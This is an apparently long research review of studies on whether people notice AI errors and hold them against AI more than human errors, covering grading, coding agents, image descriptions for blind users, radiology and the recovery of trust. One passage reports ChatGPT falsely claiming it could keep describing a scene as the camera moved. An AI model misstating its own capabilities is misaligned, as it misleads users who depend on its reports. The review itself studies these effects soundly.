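*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) presented teachers with the same grading mistakes and varied only whether they were attributed to a colleague or an AI system. Each of the 1,339 Greek teachers saw a student's exercise with five answers, already marked right or wrong, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The proposed grade was clearly wrong, because the exercise had either four right answers and deserved an 8, or one right answer and deserved a 2. The teachers then gave their own grade.

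When the proposed grade was too harsh, the teachers' grades were on average 1.38 points away from the fair one if the proposal was labelled as a colleague's, and 1.58 points away if it was labelled as the AI's. The difference of 0.20 points is about 14% of the gap under the human label. Goulas and colleagues report a difference of 0.30 points, or 22%, after adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and background, but the effect may be smaller than that. When the proposed grade was too generous, the averages were 1.93 points for the colleague and 1.81 for the AI, a difference that could easily be chance.

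So teachers corrected less of the harsh mistake when it came from the AI than when it came from the human grader, even though they rated the AI less favourably. Goulas and colleagues argue that harshness made the AI look competent. That explanation is doubtful, because the teachers rated the human as more able in both versions, and they gave these ratings only after choosing a grade. The effect was clearest among teachers who were younger, had a postgraduate degree or described themselves as good with technology, though the differences between groups were uncertain.

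Each teacher graded only one exercise, so the experiment measures how much of an error reviewers leave uncorrected, not how much less they rely on the source afterwards. A teacher might accept an AI's first harsh grade but stop using the AI once a parent complains. The student was also invented, and the marks beside each answer made the error much easier to find than it would be in a pile of real essays.

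### How many clean tests there are

In a few other studies, both kinds of adviser made the same mistake. Kox (2025) sent people on a simulated military mission behind a robot or a virtual human, which was supposed to warn them of danger but led them into a hazard. It then explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had knowingly taken the fastest route. Trustworthiness ratings did not differ between the robot and the virtual human. However, the virtual human was a character on a screen, so people may have thought of both partners as software.

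In an experiment with 250 people, Qin, Zhou and Zhong's *Why human mistakes hurt more?* found that human errors provoked stronger negative emotions than AI errors, whether the error was minor or severe. Renier and colleagues had found a small difference in the other direction.

The table shows how the main experiments measure up. "Partly" means that the researchers measured starting trust but the AI began ahead.

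| | Identical error | Starting trust equal or corrected for | Source known | Behaviour measured | Human is not the participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Study 4 only |
| Renier and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Prahl and Van Swol | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leffrang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jones and colleagues, Experiment 4 | No | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
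| Goulas and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kox | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Virtual human |

Only two of these experiments meet every condition, and their results differ. Prahl and Van Swol found that people penalized a computer more than a person for the same bad advice, while Leffrang and colleagues found no difference. Both experiments used numerical forecasts, and neither used a language model. Leffrang and colleagues had a small sample, so both results could be consistent with a fairly small true difference.

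Timing might also explain the disagreement. The bad forecast came after several good ones in Prahl and Van Swol's experiment but first in Leffrang and colleagues'. Perhaps people feel let down by a machine only once they depend on it, though the Bayesian example implies the opposite. No study seems to have tested this by varying the timing of the same error for both human and machine advisers.

Müller-Trede and colleagues found that people avoided machines and other people about equally after blatant mistakes, the only kind they tested. OwnYourAI, a website, summarises research in which an AI and a human expert each made a noticeable error and then apologised. People's reliance on the AI fell more than their reliance on the human, but the researchers did not find the same difference in people's confidence in the advice. This secondhand account deserves less weight, but if it is accurate,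 surveys of confidence could miss the larger drop in reliance on AI.

### When an AI catches the human's mistake

In many workplaces, people will meet AI as a check on a human expert. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, studied this with 157 people who played students planning their courses with a human adviser. In half the versions, the adviser missed that one of the chosen courses was invalid. Then either the adviser corrected the mistake without AI, the adviser asked an AI assistant to check the plan, or an AI monitoring the conversation flagged the problem automatically. Every student ended up with a valid schedule.

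Students still trusted the adviser less after a mistake and were less willing to use the same adviser again. Catching the mistake did not increase their trust in the AI. The declines for the adviser looked largest without AI and smallest with automatic monitoring, but these differences were not statistically significant. The experiment had six versions with only about 26 people in each, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

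The study shows that people don't simply excuse a human expert's slip, even when it does them no harm. It doesn't test whether they are harsher on machines, because only the human made mistakes. The AI also got no credit, unlike the LLM in Jones and colleagues' experiment, which gained influence by being right. This may be because the students dealt with the adviser and saw the AI do only one thing. To complete the comparison, researchers would need to add a version in which an AI adviser misses the invalid course and a person catches it.

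### How many errors people say they would accept

*Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) reports an anonymous poll of 44 radiology staff, including secretaries and administrators, at a Copenhagen hospital. The poll took place after a new AI system misclassified its first patient in a diagnosis of knee osteoarthritis. On average, staff said they would accept an error rate of 11.3% from human readers and 6.8% from AI models.

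Earlier research had found error rates of 10–14% for human readers and 13% for this AI system, so the staff's limit for humans was realistic, but their limit for AI would have excluded a system about as accurate as their colleagues. However, the poll was informal, and everyone answered the question about humans first. Lenskjold and colleagues also left out one person, who would have accepted 30% errors from humans and 80% from AI. Including that answer would shrink the gap from 4.5 percentage points to about 3.3.

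Patients have given similar answers in interviews. *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* (2024), a Swedish study, found that women were much more accepting of a cancer missed by a radiologist than one missed by AI, because they felt that people make mistakes but healthcare technology should not. In *Ethical use of artificial intelligence to prevent sudden cardiac death* (2024), several patients expected to be more understanding of a doctor's error than of an AI's.

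Two of the Swedish women reasoned that a radiologist might miss a few cancers in a day, but a fault in an AI could repeat itself wherever the hospital used the system. Someone with this worry can reasonably demand a lower error rate from the AI before it goes into use, yet be as forgiving of a single mistake by the AI as of one by a radiologist.

A much larger survey found no consistent double standard. In *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms*, Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner (2021) questioned a representative sample of 3,086 people in Germany. After some questions about credit scoring, they randomly assigned each person to answer questions about either algorithms or human experts judging whether a job applicant is suitable, whether an offender will commit another crime and whether somebody lives healthily. People expected algorithms to get roughly 20–30% of these decisions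 wrong but would accept only about 5–7%. The error rates people expected and accepted from experts were not consistently higher or lower.

People accepted slightly fewer errors from algorithms than from experts when the task was to judge job applicants. Those over 29 accepted one or two more errors per hundred from experts than from algorithms, while younger people accepted about four more from algorithms. If young people keep this attitude as they age, the average could shift towards accepting more errors from algorithms, but a single survey can't show whether they will.

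Differences in method may explain much of the disagreement with the Copenhagen poll. That poll asked hospital staff about humans and AI one after the other, which invited them to compare the two and expect more of the machine. Each German respondent judged only one kind of adviser on the three tasks. People may well hold machines to a stricter standard when prompted to compare them with humans, but apply much the same standard to either when they consider only one.

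In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (2025), 30.3% of the Australian dermatologists surveyed said they would accept an AI as a diagnostic aid only if its error rate matched that of the best-performing dermatologist, a standard hardly any dermatologist could meet. This answer need not reflect a prejudice against machines, because a doctor who already makes good diagnoses has little use for an average second opinion.

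Questions like these leave people to imagine how accurate the AI is. *The acceptability to patients with macular disease* (2026) avoided this by asking eye patients to rank ways of deciding whether they needed more treatment. The options differed in error rate, in whether a human or an AI made the decision, and in whether anyone checked it, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature mattered. Patients cared most about the error rate and having a second check. Whether a human or an AI made the decision mattered little by comparison, and which of them did the checking made almost no difference. Several patients commented that AI should not be used at all, but the rankings as a whole did not reflect this view.

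## Whether users can tell that an answer, a program or an image description is wrong

The eye patients who wanted a second check on every decision assumed that the checker would notice a mistake, but often nobody does. People don't lose trust in an adviser, human or machine, over an error they don't notice. The disputed question of whether people punish machine errors therefore depends partly on how many they notice. Many experiments on error penalties don't test whether people notice errors, because the researchers reveal them.

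### Flaws in a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning with their answers, which should give readers more chances to catch a mistake. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested how often readers do. Each of 800 online workers saw a picture and a short text about a social situation, followed by a model's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. Some explanations were sound, but in others the researchers had removed a necessary step, inserted a contradiction or added a detail found in neither the picture nor the text. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

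| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

About 15% of readers reported an error in sound reasoning, so some of those who objected to reasoning with a missing step probably hadn't noticed that the step was missing. If 15% would object to any reasoning, only about 28% of the remaining readers noticed a missing step, while just over 60% of them noticed a contradiction or an invented detail.

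Readers can find a contradiction on the page, but they have to work out for themselves what is missing. The students in the flight simulator had a similar problem when their aid failed to point something out. Missing steps were also the most common flaw in unaltered reasoning from six models. Asking a second model to check only partly solves the problem, because the models were also worst at detecting missing steps. When Park and colleagues asked specifically about missing steps, the checking model found 90% of them but also objected to half of the sound explanations.

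People who read flawed reasoning and reported an error rated their trust in the system at 1.99 on average. Those who missed the error averaged 3.12, close to the 3.23 average for sound reasoning. Noticing the error may not explain the whole gap, since people who already distrusted the system may have looked harder for mistakes.

Still, detection probably accounts for some of the differences between error types. Missing steps lowered average trust by 0.37 points, while invented details lowered it by 1.01. By a rough calculation from these figures, about half of that difference is because fewer people noticed the missing steps. Differences in detection could distort comparisons between human and machine advisers in the same way.

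Confident wording also made readers less likely to report errors. Across all the explanations, including the sound ones, readers reported an error in 50% of the tentatively worded ones and 41% of the confidently worded ones. The drop was largest for missing steps. Trust hardly differed between the two wordings.

People may catch fewer errors than this in ordinary use, when nobody asks them whether the reasoning contains an error. But these participants had little at stake, and someone making a real decision might read more carefully.

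### Code that passes its tests

People can check a program by running it, but this reveals a fault only if the example they use triggers it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people with at least basic Python skills oversee a coding agent, an AI model that writes and edits code by itself. Each person did six short tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task, failed the automatic checks in another, and had a silent defect in the third, meaning it broke a written requirement but passed the checks. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

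They fixed 10 of the 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. The table shows their progress.

| | First round (36 tasks) | Second round (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Did more than run the automatic checks | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it | 10 | 18 |

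The last row includes two defects that people fixed without a targeted check. Almost everyone did some extra checking in both rounds, so the outcome depended on what they checked. In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work might not reveal this error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

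Most successful checkers did something like picking a requirement that the supplied example had not tested, making up an input that would expose a fault and comparing the result with the correct output. But in five cases, people produced output that revealed the defect and didn't realise what it meant.

People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they fixed the defect (62%, against 43% when they didn't), perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

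Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had succeeded. In 79% of the cases where the defect remained, they rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better indicator. The 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves nearly a point more thorough on the task where they succeeded. But they gave these ratings afterwards, and finding a fault may have made them feel thorough.

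Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely used them.

Between the rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. This feedback and practice may each explain some of the improvement. A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from just six people. People fixed 75% of the defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest, so the overall success rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted.

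### Descriptions of things the user cannot see

Blind and low-vision people use multimodal models to read labels, choose clothes and identify what is around them. They often can't check the model's description against the scene.

Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, followed 20 blind and low-vision people for two weeks in late 2024 as they used an app that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants took a photo, received a one-sentence description and could then ask questions. The researchers later checked the model's output against the photos. Nearly 92% of the descriptions contained nothing false. However, the model gave answers containing false information to 22.2% of the 549 questions that could be answered from the photos, and declined to answer another 10.8%. For questions about text or graphics, 34.6%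 of the answers contained false information, including wrong medicine doses and cooking times.

Participants gave the information an average trust rating of 3.76 out of 5. Each rating covered a whole exchange, including the description, which was usually right, so the average doesn't prove that their trust was misplaced. The number of low ratings is more informative. The model gave 122 answers containing something false, but only 26 of the 446 exchanges with a completed survey received one of the two lowest trust ratings. These numbers are not directly comparable, because one exchange could contain several wrong answers and some exchanges had no rating. Still, many errors seem to have done little damage to trust.

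The low ratings typically came when the model was wrong and the user could check straight away. One participant was looking for a button on a car stereo, and the model gave the wrong location. Another asked whether a piece of cheese had blue mould on it. The model answered no, but a friend nearby could see the mould. Without the friend, the participant might well have trusted the answer.

*Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (Sakib, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with six blind and low-vision people to describe how users check a model's answers when nobody is there to help. One person scans a product's barcode before asking the model what it is. Another takes three or four photos from different angles and believes the answer if it stays the same. If the model behaves oddly with money or documents, one person calls a human volunteer instead. They also check more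 carefully when more is at stake. One double-checks medicines but doesn't care if the model confuses Coke with Pepsi.

Scanning the barcode is probably a better check than taking repeated photos because it doesn't depend on the model's reading of the picture. Repeated photos expose mistakes that vary between attempts, such as those caused by glare, but a model that consistently confuses two products will give the same wrong answer every time. Another interviewee liked to ask the model whether it was sure, and said it changed "red" to "maroon" in reply. A retraction like this may be a clue that the first answer was wrong. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, models almost never retracted a right answer, though they had been instructed to persuade.

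The people Sakib and colleagues interviewed often blamed themselves when the model got something wrong, assuming they had held the camera badly or the light was poor. They were probably right sometimes. But even when users notice an error, they may not trust the model any less if they blame the photo. Six interviews are too few to show how common this is.

Touch can help users catch errors when they are holding the object. In *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (2024), 12 blind people photographed 15 household products twice each and judged whether an older kind of recognition software had named them correctly. The software was right 76% of the time. On average, participants caught about half of its mistakes and rejected fewer than one in 20 of its correct answers. Errors were hard to catch when two products had the same shape, texture and weight, like Coke and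 Diet Coke.

With live video, users can sometimes test a claim by acting on it. *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (2025) observed blind and visually impaired people using ChatGPT's video mode. Its directions were mostly inaccurate or unclear. For example, it told one participant that a staircase was behind them when there was none. The app showed a warning against using it for live navigation, but the warning vanished quickly and screen reader users could not access it.

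One participant doubted ChatGPT's claim that it could describe the scene continuously as the camera moved, so they asked it to do so and swept the camera round the room. They heard nothing more, which showed that the claim was false. A claim about a staircase is much harder for a blind person to test safely.

Users can also compare descriptions from several models. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, asked 15 blind and low-vision people to point out unreliable claims about nine difficult images. For each image, participants received a single description, a list of nine descriptions from three models, or an overview of where the nine agreed and differed.

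| | Claims questioned per image | Perceived reliability (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| One description | 0.53 | 5.78 |
| List of nine | 2.24 | 4.76 |
| Overview of the nine | 2.62 | 3.93 |

Excluding matters of opinion, 78% of the claims participants questioned in single descriptions were wrong or unsupported, as were 88% of those they questioned with the overview, so they were not simply becoming suspicious of everything. However, models can agree on something false. Nine descriptions also contain more mistakes than one, so the counts probably exaggerate how much better people became at finding them.

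When people had only one description, they mostly judged it by whether it lacked detail or used tentative language. One participant thought a description was very reliable because it sounded factual, but it was among the descriptions with the most factual errors. Park and colleagues similarly found that confident wording makes readers less likely to object.

### Experts who can see the image

Experts can follow wrong suggestions even when they can see the image themselves, although years of training should make errors easier to find. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each a standard category for how likely cancer is. A system presented as AI suggested a category for each mammogram, and 12 of its suggestions were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time,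 whatever their experience. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 46%.

Experience protected radiologists considerably, but even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. Some of the difference in accuracy between cases with right and wrong suggestions may come from right suggestions helping rather than wrong ones doing harm. The system suggested only a category, whereas a multimodal model that drafts a full report gives the radiologist more statements to compare with the scan. The radiologist could still overlook a finding that the draft leaves out.

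### Instructions in augmented reality

*Investigating Trust in AI and Overreliance on AI-Generated Guidance* (Rejc, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, examines what happens when an augmented reality headset shows wrong instructions. Such headsets add text and markers to the wearer's view of their surroundings. The 18 participants operated a laboratory machine that mixes coloured liquids, with help from an assistant that used a language model. In the first of three tasks, the assistant gave plausible but wrong instructions for 3 of the 16 steps. A correct manual was visible next to the chat window throughout.

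Eleven people (61%) followed at least one wrong instruction. Altogether, participants followed 21 of the 54 wrong instructions they received (39%). They could have caught each error by checking the instruction against the manual or looking carefully at the machine.

Trust fell more among people who followed none of the wrong instructions than among those who followed at least one. On a five-point scale, it fell from 2.98 before the first task to 2.17 after it in the first group, and from 3.14 to 2.92 in the second. We would expect this if people lose trust mainly when they notice mistakes. But the groups had only 7 and 11 people, so the difference between the two declines could be due to chance.

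People who trusted the AI more after the first task had also followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.59). Rejc measured this trust after the errors, so the correlation could mean either that trust made people careless or that catching the AI's mistakes lowered their trust.

People who followed none of the assistant's wrong instructions completed 94% of the steps in the first task correctly, compared with 69% for people who followed at least one. The wrong instructions account for only about 12 points of this 25-point difference. The second group also did worse on the later tasks, when the assistant was always right, so they may have been less careful or less skilled from the start.

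The headset recorded how long people looked at the chat window and the manual. Those who trusted the AI more tended to look longer at the chat and less at the manual. These correlations were modest, at about 0.3. They were apparently calculated with each person's three tasks as separate observations, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is. Time spent looking at the manual in the first task did not predict how many wrong instructions people followed, but with only 18 people, a moderate relationship could easily go undetected.

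A person can look at a manual for a long time without comparing the relevant step with the assistant's instruction. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded their programmers' gaze with smart glasses and also found nothing in it that reliably predicted who would fix a silent defect. Employers probably can't use gaze to tell whether staff are checking an AI's work.

### What makes checking possible

The table compares four of these situations. The errors differed in difficulty, so the percentages can't show which kind of output is easiest to check.

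| Output | What people could check it against | How often they avoided being misled |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about a picture | The picture and the accompanying text | 39% for missing steps, 66–69% for other flaws |
| Code with a silent defect | The requirements and tests they could run | 28%, then 51% |
| Name of a product in the hand | Its shape, texture and weight | About half |
| Instructions for a machine | A correct manual and the machine itself | 61% |

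In all four cases, people had some way to check the output but still missed many of the errors. To catch an error, they had to think of a check that could reveal that particular mistake. For example, they couldn't find the billing fault with a test that didn't include a refund, or tell which kind of cola was in a can by holding it.

Prior knowledge helps people choose what to check. Skilled programmers found more defects. In Chen and colleagues' study, two of the more experienced participants doubted the numbers in a map description because they knew that models often get numbers wrong. People who lack this knowledge may not realise that they need to check, and they are often the ones who ask for help.

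Checking also takes time, so skipping it can be reasonable. Someone who only wants a soft drink loses little by trusting the model to read the label. This fits the view that people respond roughly as the evidence warrants, but only if they know when a mistake would matter. The confident programmers who handed over faulty code had overestimated how much their checks could reveal.

### Whether the modality itself affects trust

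The form of an image description or a headset instruction might itself affect how much people trust it. The most direct evidence comes from *From Following to Understanding* (2025), in which 16 people carried out tasks with augmented-reality instructions. All of them said they were generally sceptical of content from language models such as ChatGPT, but they did not express similar scepticism about the headset instructions. Some described the instructions as part of the physical task.

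However, participants were comparing their general opinion of chatbots with a particular system they had just used, which didn't show where its instructions came from, so this wasn't a comparison of the same information in two forms. In the Vienna study, where people knew they were dealing with an AI assistant, they did trust instructions in a headset less after errors. Average trust after the first task was 2.63, compared with 3.51 in an earlier group whose assistant had been accurate, though almost half of that gap had existed before either group began.

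The evidence that ease of checking matters is somewhat better. Chen and colleagues cite research in which blind people found models' answers about images more plausible than sighted evaluators did. Both groups received answers in the same form, but only the sighted evaluators could compare them with the pictures. The groups may also have differed in other ways, such as how much they depend on these tools.

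Park and colleagues suggest that a picture can make flawed reasoning seem more convincing, but they did not test a version without pictures. None of these studies gave people the same wrong statement as text, speech or a headset overlay, with the same means of checking it each time, so the effect of modality itself remains largely untested.

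## Which errors do the most damage, and whether trust recovers

Someone who notices an error has to guess what else the model will get wrong. A user who catches a chatbot miscounting the letters in a word might doubt only its counting, or might doubt all its answers. That guess affects how much trust the user loses and how many good answers would restore it.

### Errors on easy tasks

When people make mistakes, others judge their competence partly by how hard the task was. An accountant who can't add up a column of figures seems less competent than one who misreads an obscure tax rule. The same reasoning can mislead people about AI models, because these models fail at some easy tasks and succeed at some very hard ones.

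In their experiment on bids for a diagram tool, Anthis and colleagues tested whether people reason this way. Before bidding, some participants saw the tool fail on the simplest diagrams, such as three boxes in a row, and others saw it fail on the most complex, which had up to seven boxes and a fork.

People bid less after seeing more errors, but it made little difference whether the errors were on easy or hard diagrams. The average bid was $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, a gap that could be due to chance. The researchers had expected errors on easy diagrams to discourage people more. They suggest that people may not mind an odd pattern of errors if they can see what the pattern is, just as people rely on calculators even though calculators can't hold a conversation. The pattern was fairly easy to see in this experiment because the diagrams came roughly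 in order of difficulty.

The average bid could also hide a real effect, because participants bid on eight new diagrams, some simple and some complex. Anyone who had learned that the tool failed on simple diagrams had reason to bid less for those and more for the complex ones, which could leave the average unchanged. Errors on easy diagrams did lower people's ratings of how useful they expected AI to be more than errors on hard diagrams did. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI also bid less after five errors on easy diagrams than after five on hard ones.

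Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found clearer signs that people judge a machine by what humans find difficult. They gave an early version of ChatGPT 414 school maths problems. It solved 82% of them, compared with 67% for the average person, and its success was unrelated to how hard people found a problem. Participants still expected it to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest. When they learned that it had failed one problem, they lowered their expectations for another, and did so more if the failed problem was easy. By a rough calculation from the reported regressions, failing an easy problem lowered expectations of ChatGPT by about 5 percentage points more than failing a hard one. For a human test-taker, the difference was about 11 points.

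An effect of this size might not show up in the bids. With a $0.50 reward for a correct diagram, five percentage points is worth 2.5 cents, but Anthis and colleagues designed their experiment to detect gaps of about 5 cents. The two studies may therefore disagree less than they seem to.

Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment in which 905 current or expectant parents saw real failures by a parenting chatbot. In their example, a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. An answer about where to install the seat and an answer about baby food would both be useless, but a person might plausibly make the first mistake. Parents who saw less plausible errors lost 75% more trust than those who saw plausible ones. Afterwards, 39% of them chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the other group. Most of the chatbot's answers were very useful, but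 the parents had seen only failures, so some probably turned down a good tool.

Judging a model by human standards can also make people use it too much. In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, 117 people repeatedly chose between a human and an AI for two sets of maths problems and saw the result each time. Humans did better on the easy set and the AI on the hard one. When the AI had a name and a human-like manner, 34% of people ended up using it for both sets, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box".

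Whether an AI made an error may matter more to people than how easy the task was. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated an AI that had to highlight everyone near a railway track. Its rating fell by about 30 points when it missed a person who was barely visible, and by only about 12 points more when the person was easy to see.

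### Confident, serious and late errors

Confident wording makes readers less likely to notice an error, as Park and colleagues found, but it may make the error more damaging once they do. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, tested this with a betting game. Participants saw 60 questions with invented premises, each with an answer from a simulated AI system and the system's stated confidence. They decided whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their decision and learned the result. Normally, the system was right about 70% of the time and its confidence was a good guide, since every answer with a stated confidence above 55% was right.

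After ten normal questions, one group saw five wrong answers in a row with a stated confidence of 70–100%. Another group saw five right answers with a stated confidence of 10–40%. The other 45 questions were normal for everyone. Both groups then bet less than people who had seen only normal questions, and bets fell further after the confident errors. The difference in earnings was smaller. People earned 5.2 cents per question with only normal questions, 4.2 after the underconfident right answers and 4.0 after the confident wrong ones.

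This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of confidence, because the group that saw confident errors also saw the system give five wrong answers in a row. A fairer comparison would give another group the same wrong answers with low confidence. The bets are also an unusual measure of trust, since participants could bet that the system was wrong. A low bet therefore means that someone was unsure whether they had judged the answer correctly, not that they thought the system was usually wrong.

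In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) varied how serious an error was and when it happened. Their 364 participants watched an AI classify 14 images, either to find military threats or to protect children on social media. The AI made at most one error, always a false alarm. Average trust afterwards was 3.27 out of 5 in the groups assigned to minor errors and 3.03 in those assigned to serious ones. Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a serious error came on the last image, compared with 3.35 when a minor error came last.

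The clear differences were all in the military version, where participants had more reason to worry about the consequences. One participant wrote that the AI "'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." When the researchers left out the groups that had seen no errors, the evidence that serious errors were worse when they came late was no longer statistically significant.

These results seem to conflict with *When Algorithms Err*, which found that early errors reduced reliance more than late ones. But Freel and colleagues measured trust only once, after the last image, so late errors were also recent and the AI had no chance to regain trust. Their results show that recent errors strongly affect trust, but not that late errors do more lasting damage.

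The kind of mistake can also affect trust. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, asked 162 people about a chatbot that got a booking time wrong, invented a citation or suggested careers based on a gender stereotype. People were more willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after the wrong booking time than after either of the other mistakes. The three mistakes did not differ significantly in how angry people said they would be or whether they would stop using the chatbot. The study used only one example of each kind of mistake, so people might respond differently to another invented citation or biased suggestion.

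### From one task or system to another

An error does more damage if people hold it against the model on unrelated tasks. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, showed people how an unnamed LLM had answered one question and asked how likely it was to get another right. They collected 18,972 judgments across 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the LLM's answer to one did not change how likely people thought it was to get the other right.

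Errors influenced people's expectations more than successes did. A statistical model trained on the judgments predicted a 46% chance that people would change their expectations after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. For example, people would doubt the LLM on a difficult chemistry question if it failed a basic question about colour, but a correct answer to the basic question would make little difference. This is sensible if ability at hard tasks requires ability at easy ones, which is often true of people but less often of AI models.

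Other evidence suggests that doubts spread more widely. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. In a version of the betting game by Dhuliawala and colleagues, participants answered a mixture of maths and trivia questions, and the system made confident errors on only one kind. Bets fell by an average of 0.94 cents on that kind and 0.53 cents on the other, a drop more than half as large. Both kinds of question came from the same system in the same session, which may have encouraged people to connect them.

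An error by one system can also make people suspicious of others, as Longoni and colleagues found in research on public services. In one study, participants read that either an algorithm or an official in Arkansas had miscalculated disability benefits, then rated how likely Kentucky's algorithm or official was to make similar errors. The average rating on a seven-point scale was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the official. A study of fraud detection found a similar gap among people with technical training.

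All of these participants read about a failure before rating the second algorithm or official, so the gap could partly reflect what people already thought of algorithms. However, the gap also appeared when Longoni and colleagues told everyone that 35–40% of unemployment benefit calculations are wrong. It disappeared when they explained that the algorithms doing this work had little in common. The same explanation might help preserve trust in a chatbot after a rival makes a mistake, but it would be misleading if both ran on the same model.

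### How many right answers it takes

Even someone who weighs the evidence fairly may need many right answers to get over one error. Suppose they judge an adviser simply by the share of its answers that are right. If they expect 80% to be right, one error takes four right answers to offset. If they expect 95%, it takes 19, and if they expect 99%, it takes 99. In general, with an expected accuracy of p,

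right answers needed per error = p / (1 − p)

High expectations therefore slow the recovery of trust, even if people have no prejudice against machines. In practice, trust may recover faster than this if people give recent answers more weight, or more slowly if they remember errors better than successes.

Dhuliawala and colleagues varied the number of confident errors to see how long the effects lasted. The table shows average bets in cents, earnings from question 19 onwards, and how often people correctly judged the answers in the last 20 questions.

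| Confident errors | Bet, up to question 40 | Bet, after question 40 | Correct judgments, after question 40 | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 | 6.8 | 92% | $2.07 |
| 1 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 88% | $1.88 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 82% | $1.93 |
| 5 | 5.4 | 5.3 | 90% | $1.58 |
| 7 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 86% | $1.47 |
| 9 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 84% | $1.18 |

A single error had a small effect that could be due to chance. After five errors, bets had not recovered by the end of the game, although people were again judging the answers almost as well as those who had seen no confident errors. By the arithmetic above, someone who expected to judge 92% of answers correctly would need about 58 correct judgments to offset five mistakes, so 45 more questions were too few to fully restore their confidence. People still earned less by being cautious, because gains and losses were equal and a person who is right 90% of the time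 makes the most on average by betting the full 10 cents. The group that saw no confident errors also bet too little, but by a smaller amount.

Martell, Baweja and Dreslin (2025), in *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations*, showed 68 people an LLM's answers to 20 trivia questions. Only the third answer was wrong. Trust dropped immediately, then recovered much more slowly than people's ratings of how reliable each answer was. Some participants still expressed distrust at the end, despite 17 correct answers in a row.

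The slow recovery may be rational. A person can see that the current answer is right and still remember that the model got an earlier one wrong, so trust in the model should change more slowly than ratings of single answers. The error also came after only two right answers, when people had little evidence that the model was accurate.

### Apologies, explanations and signs of learning

Martell and colleagues also compared three ways of helping trust recover: showing confidence scores, explaining what the system could do, and giving users some control and a way to send feedback. Recovery was the same with all three. Every participant got one of them, so the study can't show whether any worked better than doing nothing.

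Chatbots often apologise when a user points out a mistake. In the study by Ashktorab and colleagues, participants compared three kinds of apology, each followed by a corrected answer. The first only said "I'm sorry", the second explained the cause of the mistake, and the third acknowledged its effect on the user. People preferred the explanation overall, especially when the chatbot had given a wrong booking time. When it had repeated a gender stereotype, they preferred the apology that acknowledged the effect, and some felt that blaming the training data was an excuse. When it had invented a citation, there was no clear favourite.

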